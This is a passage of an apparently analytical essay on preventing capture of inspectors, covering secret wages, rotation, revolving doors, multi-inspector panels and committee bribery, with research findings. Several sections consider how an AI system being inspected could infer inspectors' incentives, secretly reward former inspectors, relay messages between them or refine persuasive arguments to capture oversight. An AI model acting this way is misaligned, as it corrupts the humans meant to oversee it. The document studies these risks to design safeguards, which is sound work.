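The card game also fails for some cards. If the developer knows the auditor holds a 1, it knows it cannot win the prize. The auditor doesn't know the developer's card and expects £5.05 million from reporting, so she would accept a bribe of £5.1 million to stay silent, which leaves the developer £4.9 million. Slides for an earlier version of the paper, Clausen and Stapenhurst (2023), *Deterring Bribery with Scotch Hold ’em Poker*, give a formula for what the two could gain by hiding the evidence once both knew both cards. With cards of 0.8 and 0.6, they would gain about three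 quarters of the stake.

A very capable AI system might be able to infer an inspector's secret incentives without stealing any information. It could compare the inspector's questions, working hours and past decisions with those of hundreds of other inspectors, or make small test offers and study the replies. Ortner and Chassang suggest basing pay on things an inspectee cannot see, such as length of service, qualifications or past reports, but a system with access to personnel records could use them to work out the wage.

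### Secrets that only the principal holds

Keeping the wage secret from the inspector as well would stop the inspector from revealing it, but would also remove the advantage of secret wages. Negotiations break down because one side knows something that the other doesn't. If neither side knows the wage, and neither minds risk, they can bargain over the average. An inspector who knows only that wages average 153 would expect to lose 0.2 × 153, or about 31, by lying, and the factory could work out the same figure and offer 32. To deter the discharge, the average would again have to be 500.

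Secrets of this kind still have other uses. The hidden card makes it harder for a mediator to sort winning cards from losing ones, as long as the players also have secrets from each other. The principal also benefits from hiding which reports it will recheck, because the factory's inspector faces a one-in-five chance of exposure only if neither party knows this in advance. If they knew, they could lie in the other four out of five reports at no risk, and the inspector would do it for almost nothing.

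The principal can protect such a secret by choosing which reports to check only after they arrive, using a random draw that nobody can predict or influence. The inspectee then has nothing to discover while it is negotiating. The regulator could likewise draw the hidden card after the auditor has reported. But an inspector's wage or card has to exist during the negotiation, so the principal cannot protect it this way.

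### Can an inspector prove its wage?

The inspector may want to reveal its secret wage to the factory, but Ortner and Chassang assume that it cannot prove what it is paid. Merely claiming a high wage does little to convince the factory, because a poorly paid inspector would make the same claim to get a bigger bribe.

If inspectors had genuine payslips to show and shared in the gains from any deal, few of their wages would stay secret. The best-paid inspectors would show their payslips to justify a high price, and the factory would conclude that anyone who hid theirs earned less. The best paid of the rest would then want to show theirs, and so on, until the factory knew nearly everyone's wage.

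The principal can avoid this by varying something that leaves no written record. Ortner and Chassang suggest paying all inspectors the same and secretly watching some more closely. This also seems fairer, since an honest inspector loses nothing. They compare it with Operation Ampscam in New York, where police officers posed as inspectors of electrical work and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. Contractors could not tell the officers from ordinary inspectors, and the officers had far more to lose by taking a bribe.

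Promotions and discretionary bonuses also leave less proof than a written wage, but they require inspectors to trust the principal, who could save money by giving everyone the low reward. Ortner and Chassang suggest fixing the total budget first, so the principal gains nothing by changing how it divides the money.

Stapenhurst and Clausen would give each player a deck of fake cards, so that showing a card proves nothing. A principal could likewise give every inspector a convincing payslip for each wage level. Electronic messages are more difficult, because an inspector might be able to prove mathematically what the principal sent. Stapenhurst and Clausen expect that methods from electronic voting, which stop voters from proving to a vote buyer how they voted, could solve this problem. Such methods would not help if the inspectee can tell from the inspector's voice or messages which payslip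 is real.

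## Does rotation break the relationships that capture inspectors?

Secret wages and other private information make it harder to negotiate a bribe, but a plant manager and an inspector who have worked together for years may never need to negotiate. The inspector overlooks a fault, and later the manager recommends the inspector for a job. Neither has proposed anything that a court could call a deal. Rotation is meant to prevent this by moving inspectors on before such a relationship develops.

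### Capture without cash

Stigler's 1971 theory attributes capture to differences in how well each side can organise. A regulated industry has few members, each with a lot at stake, while consumers are many and poorly informed. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson and lists what an organised industry can offer: lobbying, campaign money and a job after politics.

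The economist Sam Peltzman extended this approach, and Dal Bó starts his review with it. Later writers have found Stigler's account too stark. Another anniversary essay in ProMarket criticizes him for overclaiming, and Moss and Carpenter conclude from newer evidence that capture varies in degree and takes several forms.

One of these forms involves no reward. In an interview with ProMarket, the law professor James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which regulators are more likely to adopt a view if it comes from people they identify with, look up to, or know socially. Kwak developed the idea to explain why American bank regulators were so lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, when many of them seem to have sincerely believed that deregulation served the public. He expects the effect to be strongest when an industry looks like the future and its business is very technical.

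In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many large banks, asked the finance professor David Beim to examine its work (Beim 2014, US Senate testimony). Beim's report described "excessive deference" to the banks. A footnote quoted a supervisor as saying, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused.

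This is one person's impression, but if deference can take hold in weeks, moving supervisors every few years comes too late. CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) reports that some of the people Beim interviewed blamed the deference on supervisors' lack of seniority, training, experience and confidence. Rotation could make that worse by repeatedly replacing supervisors who have learned the job with newcomers.

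### What do future employers reward?

Many regulators later work for the companies they regulated. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* cites a 2017 study by Shive and Forster, who found that 31 percent of 994 listed financial firms had a former regulator on the board or in senior management. Chicago Booth notes that critics of the practice long relied on anecdotes, but researchers now have data on individual careers.

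Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, studied US patent examiners, who decide on applications filed by law firms and sometimes go on to work for one. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, summarise the findings. Examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and other inventors cited those patents less often, which suggests the examiners had applied a lower standard. The favouritism was weaker when jobs were scarce, for example in a recession. That is hard to explain if examiners favoured firms they admired and wanted to work for, because their admiration should not depend on whether a firm is hiring.

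Other studies that De Chiara and Schwarz review suggest that employers reward competence. Brazilian health officials who later joined private suppliers had bought products at lower prices. Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who left for law firms had, if anything, enforced the rules more aggressively, although those who went to firms in Washington tended to be laxer.

Both motives can affect the same person. At the rating agency Moody's, the more accurate analysts were more likely to get jobs with the investment banks whose securities they rated. So were analysts who had rated particular deals of those banks unusually generously. An analyst could therefore have an excellent overall record and still favour a future employer, and an agency that checked only average accuracy would miss the favouritism.

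### Why a promise needs a future

An inspector who stays silent in return for a later favour has to trust the inspectee to deliver it. If repeated dealings build this trust, as Tirole argued, organisations may want to keep the relationship between inspector and inspectee short.

Suppose the factory gains π = 100 from each discharge that the inspector conceals, and afterwards owes the inspector a favour that costs it b. If it breaks its word, the inspector never covers for it again, so it has to treat its waste and gains nothing. Let δ be the chance, after each visit, that the two will meet at another one. The factory keeps its promise if the favour costs no more than the future gains it protects:

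b ≤ (δ + δ² + δ³ + …)(π − b) = δ(π − b)/(1 − δ).

This simplifies to

b ≤ δπ.

The factory can credibly promise the inspector a favour worth at most δπ, where π is the factory's gain. An inspector who accepts loses the wage w with probability q, and so wants a favour worth at least qw. A wage of δπ/q is therefore enough to prevent the deal. With q still at 0.2, rotation lowers δ and so reduces the wage the principal has to pay.

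| Chance that the two meet again | Largest favour the factory can credibly promise | Wage that prevents the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 250 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | Any positive wage |

The calculation applies only to favours that come after the report. When a factory pays cash in advance, the risk of being cheated shifts from the inspector to the factory, which has to trust the inspector to report as agreed.

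If both sides know the date of the last visit, the deal should in theory collapse. The factory has no reason to pay after the last visit, so the inspector will report honestly on that visit. The factory then loses nothing by withholding payment after the second-to-last visit, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. In practice, people often cooperate until near the end. Tirole cites work by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showing that this can be rational when each side is unsure what kind of person the other is.

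Tirole thinks the inspectee is usually better placed than the principal to win an inspector's loyalty through a long relationship, because it knows what the inspector saw and can tell at once whether the inspector kept the bargain. The principal may need years of reports to judge the inspector's loyalty, and senior people tend to change posts more often than those below them. Tirole sees the use of outside consultants and France's mobile corps of senior civil servants as ways to keep relationships short. An anonymous journal referee is an extreme case, because the author and the referee deal with each other only once.

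### Rotation in the laboratory

The German government introduced rotation for sensitive posts in a 1998 directive, with little evidence that it worked. Abbink's *Staff Rotation* (1999, final version 2004) tested the idea in an experiment at the University of Bonn.

Participants played firms and officials for 30 rounds, and the instructions never mentioned bribery. A firm could send an official up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, and the official received three times the amount. The official then chose between an option that gave both of them 36 talers and one that gave the firm 56 and the official 30. The second option also cost each of the 16 other participants 3 talers. If the official accepted a transfer, there was a 0.3 percent chance that both players would lose everything they had earned.

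Abbink compared 54 participants who got a new random partner each round with 36 from an earlier experiment who kept the same partner throughout.

| | Same partner | New partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds in which the official chose the harmful option | 43.3% | 14.3% |

Purely selfish players would neither offer bribes nor return favours under either arrangement. The fixed pairs often did both, even though they knew when the game would end. Rotation led firms to offer less in bribes and made officials who had been offered a bribe less likely to do what the firm wanted.

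Later experiments confirm the effect on officials more clearly than the effect on firms. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned fewer favours to strangers, and German firms responded by offering bribes less often. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) studied officials who had committed to reciprocating bribes. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

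Abbink's participants could not recognise one another or find out how anyone had behaved in other pairs. Outside the laboratory, a new inspector can ask colleagues about a company. The experiment also left out the drawbacks of rotation, such as the need for training and the loss of experience.

Rotation may do little if the inspectee picks the replacement. Under Gujarat's old audit system, false reports were common even though auditors could serve the same plant for only three years.

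### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. They usually live nearby, and from the start Congress worried that they would lose their objectivity through daily contact with the plant's staff. The NRC responded by limiting how long an inspector could stay at one plant. In *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, Callan (1997) recounts how the limit changed over the first two decades.

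| Date | Longest stay at one plant | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | To protect objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | Moving was expensive and turnover was high |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Forced moves would drive out experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | To protect objectivity and bring in fresh eyes |
| From 1998 | 7 years, phased in | To save moving costs |
| 2025 | 10 years | Posts were hard to fill |

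The 2025 decision appears in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025). Commissioner Hanson voted for it because inspectors who have to move at least every seven years are hard to recruit and keep (*Commissioner Hanson’s Comments on SECY-25-0042*, 2025). In June 2026 the agency extended the ten-year limit to resident inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities (NRC, 2026).

Rotation sacrifices considerable expertise. A 1983 government audit found that inspectors typically took one to two years to get to know a plant. If it takes two, an inspector is fully proficient for only a third of a three-year stay, 60 percent of a five-year stay, 71 percent of a seven-year stay and 80 percent of a ten-year stay. Most of the gain comes from the first few extra years, so lost expertise is a weaker argument for extending stays from seven years to ten than it was for extending them from three to five.

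These figures assume that inspectors stay for the full period, but many leave sooner, and a maximum stay does nothing to keep them long enough to become good at the job. In late 1997, when the limit was five years, the average junior resident inspector had been at their current plant for only 1.36 years. More than a fifth of resident inspectors had left the programme in the previous year, some for other posts in the agency.

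Callan writes that the five-year limit "appears to have contributed" to objectivity but gives no measurement, so it is hard to say what the NRC gives up when it lengthens the limit. Comparing the findings of long-serving inspectors with those of visiting colleagues would help, although a long-serving inspector might find fewer faults because the plant had improved.

The agency also uses measures that cost less than moving an inspector's household. It discourages inspectors from attending social events with plant employees (NRC 2022). NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* requires each resident inspector to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, and requires managers to assess inspectors' objectivity every year. A week elsewhere lets inspectors compare their own plant with another, but does little to reduce the chance that they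 will deal with the same plant managers again.

Rotation can also fail because the rules allow exceptions. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) investigated an inspector who finished a stay at one plant, worked at the agency on matters involving the plant's owner, and then became resident inspector at a neighbouring plant run by the same company. The investigators found no breach of policy, so a limit on time at one site evidently doesn't limit time spent with one company. A 2024 revision had allowed managers to approve consecutive stays even at the same plant, while other guidance still set a seven-year maximum. The investigators criticised this inconsistency.

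### The inspectee stays

Rotation replaces the inspector but not the firm, which can build a reputation among inspectors for rewarding leniency. De Chiara and Schwarz study a firm that faces a new inspector in every period, so no inspector can reward or punish it later. The firm can still capture every inspector by hiring those who were lenient, because new inspectors see how it treated earlier ones. If it failed to reward one, the next would have no reason to be lenient.

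In the factory example, suppose each inspector visits only once, but after every visit the factory has a 95 percent chance of facing another inspector. If later inspectors know whether the factory kept its promises, it can credibly promise a favour of up to 0.95 × 100 = 95. The wage needed to prevent the deal is then 475, even though no inspector returns.

The result depends on later inspectors finding out when the factory breaks a promise. If only half of them find out, the factory could cheat every inspector and still get help from the other half, so the largest promise it would keep falls to 47.5. If none of them find out, it has no reason to keep any promise.

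De Chiara and Schwarz think a job can be a better reward than a bribe because a firm can hire a former inspector openly, which helps its reputation among other inspectors, while a bribe has to stay hidden. The firm and the inspector also don't have to discuss terms, so protecting whistleblowers or monitoring meetings may reveal nothing. Rotation works better against secret favours than against public ones.

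Frequent rotation might even make a job in the industry more attractive. An inspector who doesn't want to move a family across the country has to find another employer, and the local plant may be an obvious choice.

### Closing the revolving door

A principal can forbid inspectors to work for the companies they inspected. A blanket ban stops companies from rewarding inspectors with jobs, but it also denies companies access to people who understand the rules. The agency may also have to pay more to attract good inspectors, since the job no longer leads to a better one.

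De Chiara and Schwarz usually prefer a conditional ban, which bars the firm from hiring only those inspectors who reported no evidence against it. The factory could then hire an inspector who had exposed a discharge but not one who had kept quiet, so it could no longer reward silence with a job. The ban is particularly useful against a patient firm, whose promises are worth so much that outbidding them with bonuses would be very expensive. It also gives inspectors a reason to look harder, because those who find and report evidence can still work for the firm later.

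The ban also applies to an honest inspector whose factories were all clean. De Chiara and Schwarz assume that inspectors cannot fabricate evidence; if they could, the ban would give them a reason to invent a violation to keep a future job open. The ban may also weaken a firm's reason to behave well, since the firm can hire good inspectors only after they have found something wrong. Where each inspector files many reports, De Chiara and Schwarz find that basing the ban on the early ones may be enough. If only late reports counted, the firm could always try to bargain for leniency at the start.

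Many governments instead use a cooling-off period, which makes former officials wait before they join the industry. The wait makes the job only slightly less valuable as a reward. If an inspector values a benefit 10 percent less for each year of delay, a two-year wait reduces the value of a job from 100 to 81, and the firm can make up the difference by offering a job worth about 123. De Chiara and Schwarz find that a waiting period can reduce the bonus needed for honest reports and that its length should depend on what the inspector reported. They doubt that the same period suits every industry.

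If a firm and an inspector can reliably enforce a secret agreement, restricting either cash bribes or later jobs for inspectors makes the other more attractive. De Chiara and Schwarz suggest that this may help explain why bribery is more common in poor countries and the revolving door in rich ones.

### When the inspectee needs no time

Rotation gives a human briber less time to learn what an inspector wants, fears or tends to overlook. An AI system that could learn this from a first conversation, or from the inspector's published work, would lose little when a new inspector arrived. The principal would still lose expertise at each rotation. After ten rotations, the system might have learned from ten inspectors, while the newest inspector would know only what the others had written down.

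Rotation would still limit favours that depend on meeting the same person again. But a widely used AI system could meet its former inspectors whenever they logged in as ordinary customers, recognise them by an agreed phrase, and reward them with good advice or help for a relative. New inspectors would have to learn that the system keeps such promises, which is harder when the reward is private help than when it is a public job. If the system could show them convincing proof that it had kept its promises, it could build the same reputation as the firm in De Chiara and Schwarz's model.

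A ban on later employment is enforceable because contracts, tax records and colleagues can reveal a job. A ban on later benefits from an AI system would have to cover everything the system does for former inspectors, their families and anyone acting for them, for as long as it might remember a debt. The principal might do better to control the system, by hiding inspectors' identities from it or erasing its memory of inspections. These measures would not be enough if the system could recognise an inspector's writing or store a record elsewhere.

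The principal may also be able to rotate the inspectee if it is an AI system, which is more practical to replace than a nuclear plant. If the principal replaces the system soon after each inspection, the inspector has less reason to expect a later reward. This works only if the replacement doesn't honour its predecessor's promises. A new version with the same aims and access to the old records might honour them to show the next inspector that it will keep its own.

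## Are several inspectors harder to capture than one?

When the principal rotates inspectors, a factory has to win over each new one. If the principal instead sends five at once and each finds proof of the discharge, the factory has to silence all five, because any one report would expose it.

### Dividing the price of silence

Suppose each inspector earns a reward R for reporting a discharge and has nothing else to lose. Silence then costs the factory R per inspector, or 5R altogether. The discharge is worth π = 100 to the factory, so a reward of 20 deters it, where a lone inspector would need 100. With n inspectors who all hold the evidence, the reward has to be

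R = π/n.

The saving is smaller than it looks, because the principal pays 5 × 20 = 100 if a factory pollutes anyway and all five inspectors report it. Wages bring no saving. With q = 0.2, each of the five inspectors would need a wage of 100 at risk, for the same total of 500 that one inspector needed, and the principal has to find and train five people instead of one.

A small reward makes false accusations less tempting. An inspector with a wage of 50 and a reward of 100 could gain 70 on average by accusing a clean factory. With a reward of 20, the gain falls to 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 6, and raising the wage to 80 would eliminate it.

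Several inspectors are also more likely than one to find evidence, but they may not all find it. Xiong (2022), in *Redundant Bureaucracy or Efficient Supervision*, studies two inspectors who search separately and an inspectee who knows what each has found. If both have proof, each needs a reward of half the stake. If only one has it, the inspectee has to bribe only that inspector, who therefore needs a reward of the whole stake. Either way, the principal pays the same total as it would to a single successful inspector, so it gains only from the better odds of finding proof. If each inspector finds proof half the time, at least one does three quarters of the time. Xiong concludes that a second inspector is always worth hiring, but in this model inspectors cost nothing apart from their rewards.

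### How many reports should it take?

A principal may not want to act on one inspector's word. If it acts only when t of the n inspectors report a violation, the factory needs to silence only n − t + 1 of them, and the reward rises to

R = π/(n − t + 1).

If at least three of five inspectors must report the factory for it to be penalized, the factory can escape by silencing three of them. Each inspector then needs a reward of about 33 instead of 20.

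A higher threshold protects clean factories from mistakes. Suppose each honest inspector wrongly accuses a clean factory 5 percent of the time and misses a real discharge 20 percent of the time, independently of the other inspectors.

| Reports needed, out of five | Inspectors the factory must silence | Reward that deters, if all five have proof | Clean factories wrongly accused | Discharges missed without any bribery |
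|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 23% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 4 | 25 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 33 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 5 | 1 | 100 | Almost none | 67% |

Acting on a single report makes bribery expensive, but nearly a quarter of clean factories would be falsely accused. Requiring two reports prevents most of those accusations and raises the necessary reward by only 5.

Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, uses work by the economists Sah and Stiglitz to ask when two officials should both have to approve a project. The same reasoning applies to two inspectors. If f is the chance of a false accusation and m the chance of a miss, the principal should insist on both reports when

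(share of clean factories) × f(1 − f) × (harm of a false accusation) > (share of polluters) × m(1 − m) × (benefit of catching one).

With the error rates above and nine factories in ten clean, acting on one report is better than requiring two only if catching a polluter is worth at least 2.7 times the harm of accusing a clean factory. This calculation ignores bribery, which favours acting on one report because a factory needs to bribe only one inspector if both must report. The principal could compromise by letting a single report trigger a closer inspection instead of a penalty, so that a mistaken report would only inconvenience a clean factory.

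Another way to limit false accusations is to send one inspector to look for evidence against the factory and another to look for evidence in its favour. Laffont describes a model of this kind by Dewatripont and Tirole, in which the principal can base rewards only on the final decision. An inspector who has found proof of guilt and expects a reward for a conviction has no reason to look for proof of innocence, which would lose him the reward. Two inspectors with opposite tasks don't have this conflict, as long as they don't collude.

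### Setting two inspectors against each other

An honest second inspector is the easiest to model. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) is about shareholders who can use internal auditors, who cost nothing but take bribes, and external auditors, who are expensive but honest. The best contract may involve sending in the external auditors at random. In the factory example, repeating one inspection in five would produce the 20 percent chance of exposure that the inspector fears. The external auditor is assumed never to collude, so it doesn't matter what the two auditors say to each other.

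Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) show in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* that two inspectors who would both take bribes can still keep each other honest. Suppose a firm has a secret worth 100 and both inspectors have proof of it. The firm can afford to pay each of them at most 50. If their reports differ, the principal pays 60 to the inspector who produced the proof and gives the other a punishment as bad as losing 60. If the reports agree, neither gets anything extra.

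| | The other inspector tells the truth | The other inspector lies |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 0 | 60 |
| Lies for a bribe of 50 | −10 | 50 |

Each inspector does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. Both therefore report the secret, their reports agree, and the principal pays no reward. With only one inspector, the principal would have had to pay 100 each time. The scheme works whenever the reward and the punishment both exceed half of what the secret is worth.

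Both inspectors would be better off if they both lied, so the principal has to stop them from agreeing to do so. Kofman and Lawarrée assume that the principal can keep them from communicating, which they find reasonable when it has many inspectors to choose from. They warn that collusion is more likely if the same people play the game repeatedly. A single conversation might do little harm, since each inspector would still gain by breaking a promise to lie, but two inspectors who expect to work together for years have a better reason to keep that promise.

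Sending two inspectors everywhere is expensive, so Kofman and Lawarrée ask whether the principal could send the second one only sometimes and make the punishment heavier. This may not work however heavy the punishment is, because if each inspector expects the other to take the bribe, neither expects to be caught. Suppose the second inspector visits half of the firms that the first has cleared, the reward is 90, and inspectors don't know whether they are first or second. An inspector would then lie for a bribe of 30, and the firm could afford up to 67 per bribe.

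Always telling the second inspector that it is second doesn't help either. The second inspector then knows that the first one lied, and it wants 90 to keep quiet. But the first inspector knows the firm will pay this bribe, so it asks for almost nothing, and the two bribes together stay within the firm's 100.

The principal can stop the bribery by telling the second inspector half the time that it is second, without letting the firm know when it has done so. An inspector who knows it is second turns down any ordinary bribe and reports, which exposes the first inspector to punishment. If the punishment is equivalent to losing 220, inspectors who don't know their position want at least 62 to lie, and the firm can afford only 60. As with secret wages, the scheme fails if the firm learns the secret, because it could then pay the informed inspectors 90 and everyone else as little as 18.

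### Dividing what inspectors know

The principal can also give inspectors different parts of the evidence. Laffont describes his 1999 model with Martimort, in which splitting supervision between regulators makes side contracts harder to arrange.

Suppose a firm has two facts to hide. Hiding one is worth 8 to the firm, and hiding both is worth 24. A regulator who discovers both can demand 24 for silence, so the government has to offer 24 for an honest report. If two regulators each discover one fact, neither knows what the other has found or will disclose. Each can be sure only that the firm will pay up to 8, so the government can get both reports for 16. A regulator willing to risk a refusal might hold out for a larger bribe, which would reduce the government's saving.

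Laffont calls the assumption that separated regulators won't collude a "major weakness" of this and similar arguments. Two regulators who share everything they know and act together are no better than one. He thinks separation can keep some of its benefit if the government ensures that the regulators know different things, because people bargain less efficiently when each knows things the other doesn't. He also warns against letting regulators supervise each other, since they can then easily trade leniency. His work with Meleu suggests that developing countries would gain the most from separating regulators but would also find it hardest to keep them separate.

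### Capturing a majority for almost nothing

Bribing a committee sounds more expensive than bribing one person. Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, shows that it can be almost free.

Suppose five inspectors vote on whether to certify a factory, and the majority decides. Each would lose 40 if a polluting factory passed, because the public would blame the whole panel. The factory promises each inspector 1 for a vote in its favour, plus another 40 if that vote is decisive.

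The factory pays an inspector 41 for a decisive vote in its favor and 1 for a vote in its favor that isn't decisive. An inspector loses 40 by casting a decisive vote for the factory, so voting for it yields a net gain of 1 in either case. All five inspectors therefore vote for the factory, which means no single vote is decisive and the factory pays a total of 5. If it could offer only a plain payment for each vote, it would have to give three inspectors a little over 40 each, or about 120.

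This trick doesn't work when a single report is enough to fail the factory. All five inspectors must then stay silent, and any one of them could ruin the plan by reporting, so the factory must pay each one the full 41, or 205 in total. Dal Bó finds that the cheap offers work under any voting rule except unanimity.

A panel is also harder to capture if its members vote secretly. In the version published in 2007, Dal Bó says a key condition is that the outsider can reward decisive votes differently, which it can't do without learning how each member voted. Bribery also becomes more expensive if inspectors have a personal stake in their own votes. If each inspector would lose 20 by voting falsely, whatever the panel decided, the factory would have to pay every one of them at least 20, or 100 in all. A principal should therefore reward inspectors for their own reports rather than for the panel's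 verdict, and keep those reports hidden from the inspectee.

As another protection, Dal Bó suggests letting any member switch the panel to unanimity by secret vote. The outsider would then have to satisfy every member. If the switch required everyone's agreement, the outsider could block it by paying just one member.

Even a briber who can't make such elaborate promises may be able to buy a majority cheaply. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, study committee members who don't know how strongly the others oppose a proposal. Suppose two of three members must vote in favour, and passing the proposal would cost each member between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. To be certain of success by bribing two members, the briber must offer each 100. If it bribes all three, about 30 each is enough, for a total of 89. The third bribe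 makes each member less likely to cast the deciding vote, so each accepts less. In their model, the cheapest way to be certain of success is to bribe at least about 1.5 times as many members as the votes needed, or the whole committee if it is smaller than that. The more widely the members' possible losses vary, the more members the briber should pay, and with enough variation it should pay everyone, however large the committee.

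### Two officials, one decision

Many organisations require two people to approve a decision, a rule known as the four-eyes principle. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it in an experiment with 192 participants at the University of Munich. A player acting as a firm could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could then do a favour that was worth 16 to the firm but cost the official 4 and the public 24.

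In some sessions one official decided, and in others two officials decided together. If the two disagreed, they could revise their choices and then exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the honest option took effect, so either of them could block the favour. A single official completed the corrupt deal in 25 percent of cases. If two such officials had decided independently, both would have agreed to it about 6 percent of the time. But the pairs completed it in 47 percent of cases when each received the full bribe, and in 42 percent when they had to share it.

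The firms and officials stayed together for ten rounds, so an official who returned a favour could expect more bribes. Schikora thinks the pairs were better than individuals at working this out, and reports that arguments about profit crowded out concern for others in the pairs' discussions. Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, compared China and Germany and also found more corruption among groups than among individuals, both when groups paid bribes and when they received them. The evidence on the bribers is less consistent. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, found that having two people decide together whether to offer a bribe made no difference in a single encounter and reduced bribes in repeated ones.

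These results are stronger evidence against joint decisions than against separate reports. Schikora's officials could talk, agreed on one answer and earned nothing by exposing a corrupt partner. Kofman and Lawarrée's inspectors report separately and gain by contradicting each other. The rechecks in Gujarat's pollution audits were closer to Kofman and Lawarrée's scheme, but the trial didn't isolate their effect.

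### One argument for five inspectors

A factory that bribes five inspectors has to pay five times. If it instead has a persuasive argument that its discharge is harmless, it can use that argument on all five with almost no extra effort. In that case, how much it helps to have five inspectors depends on whether they fall for the same arguments.

Suppose all five must be persuaded, since one report would expose the factory. If their reactions are independent, the chance of persuading all five is the chance of persuading one, raised to the fifth power. If their reactions are perfectly correlated, an argument that convinces one convinces all five. The middle column shows a mixed case in which they react alike half the time and independently the other half.

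| Chance of persuading one inspector | All five, if independent | All five, in the mixed case | All five, if perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.9 |

Five independent inspectors defend well against a mediocre argument but poorly against an excellent one. If each inspector has a 0.9 chance of being persuaded, the principal would need 34 of them to bring the chance of failure back down to 0.03. In the mixed case, no number would be enough, because the chance of failure can never fall below 0.45.

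Requiring several reports before the principal acts makes the panel easier to capture. If the principal requires reports from three of the five inspectors, the factory has to persuade only three of them. If the inspectors are independent and the factory has a 0.5 chance of persuading each, it succeeds half the time, just as it would against one inspector. With a 0.9 chance, it succeeds 99 percent of the time, so the panel is easier to capture than a single inspector.

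### Making inspectors fail separately

Keeping inspectors apart until they have filed their reports prevents discussions like the one Schikora's officials had, and stops one persuaded inspector from winning over the rest. But it also prevents an inspector who has spotted the flaw in an argument from warning the others. Separation doesn't remove weaknesses the inspectors already share, such as a wrong rule they all learned from the same textbook.

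Choosing inspectors with different training addresses that problem more directly. A chemist may accept a false account of the factory's finances that an accountant would reject, and the accountant may accept a false account of its chemistry. Mixed training helps most if one inspector's report is enough to trigger further checks. If the panel votes, a majority without the relevant knowledge can overrule the one member who has it.

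Inspectors can also examine different evidence. One might sample the river while another counts the treatment chemicals the factory has bought and a third interviews the night shift. An explanation for a bad water sample doesn't explain why the factory bought no chemicals, so the factory needs several plausible explanations that are consistent with each other. But dividing the evidence makes bribery cheaper. If only the inspector with the purchase records can prove the discharge, the factory needs to bribe only that inspector, and the necessary reward rises back from 20 to 100. The principal can avoid this by giving each kind of evidence to two inspectors, but this requires a larger team.

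A much richer inspectee requires a much larger team to keep each reward low. If the violation were worth 10,000, five inspectors who all had proof would each need a reward of 2,000, and it would take 100 inspectors to bring the reward down to 100. Extra inspectors don't help against an offer that no reward can match, unless the inspectee can't make such an offer to every inspector. An AI system that could promise one inspector a cure might be able to promise one to all of them.

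Inspectors are also harder to keep separate when they all have to question the system they are inspecting. The system can carry messages between them, tell each one, truthfully or not, that the others have agreed, and try an argument on the first inspector and improve it for the second. The principal could reduce this by giving each inspector a copy of the system with no record of the other conversations. That would stop the system from learning between interviews, but every copy could still arrive at the same persuasive argument independently.

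## Who inspects the inspectors?

Most of the safeguards so far depend on someone catching a dishonest inspector. The factory's inspector fears losing the wage because one false report in five is discovered, and Gujarat's auditors knew that engineers might repeat their readings. But a recheck helps little if the factory can bribe the person who does it. A third person could check the second, and a fourth could check the third, but the factory might still bribe whoever checks last.

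The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) contrasts Juvenal with a character in Plato's *Republic* who finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. If every guardian does need one, enforcing any rule would seem to require an endless supply of guardians, which no society has. Yet people do obey many rules, and Hurwicz lists several ways the series of guardians can end.

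Some rules need no guardian because a device enforces them, such as one in a car park that slashes the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit. In other cases, somebody gains by exposing wrongdoing. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Higher judicial officials advanced their careers and protected themselves from blame by catching those involved in a sting operation. Voters can also act as the last guardians by removing supervisors who tolerate corruption, but they first have to find out about it, usually from officials and journalists who may have their own reasons to lie.

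### Guards in a circle

Hurwicz also imagines three guards who watch each other. Guard 1 looks after a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Hurwicz says that this works if watching people makes them truthful, but that assumption is in doubt. If the treasure is worth 90, the guards can take 30 each, and there is no fourth guard to report them.

*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) objects that when guards monitor each other in a circle, each has some control over the guard who watches him. Guard 1 can offer to overlook guard 3's failings if guard 3 overlooks guard 2's, and guard 2 can then safely overlook a theft.

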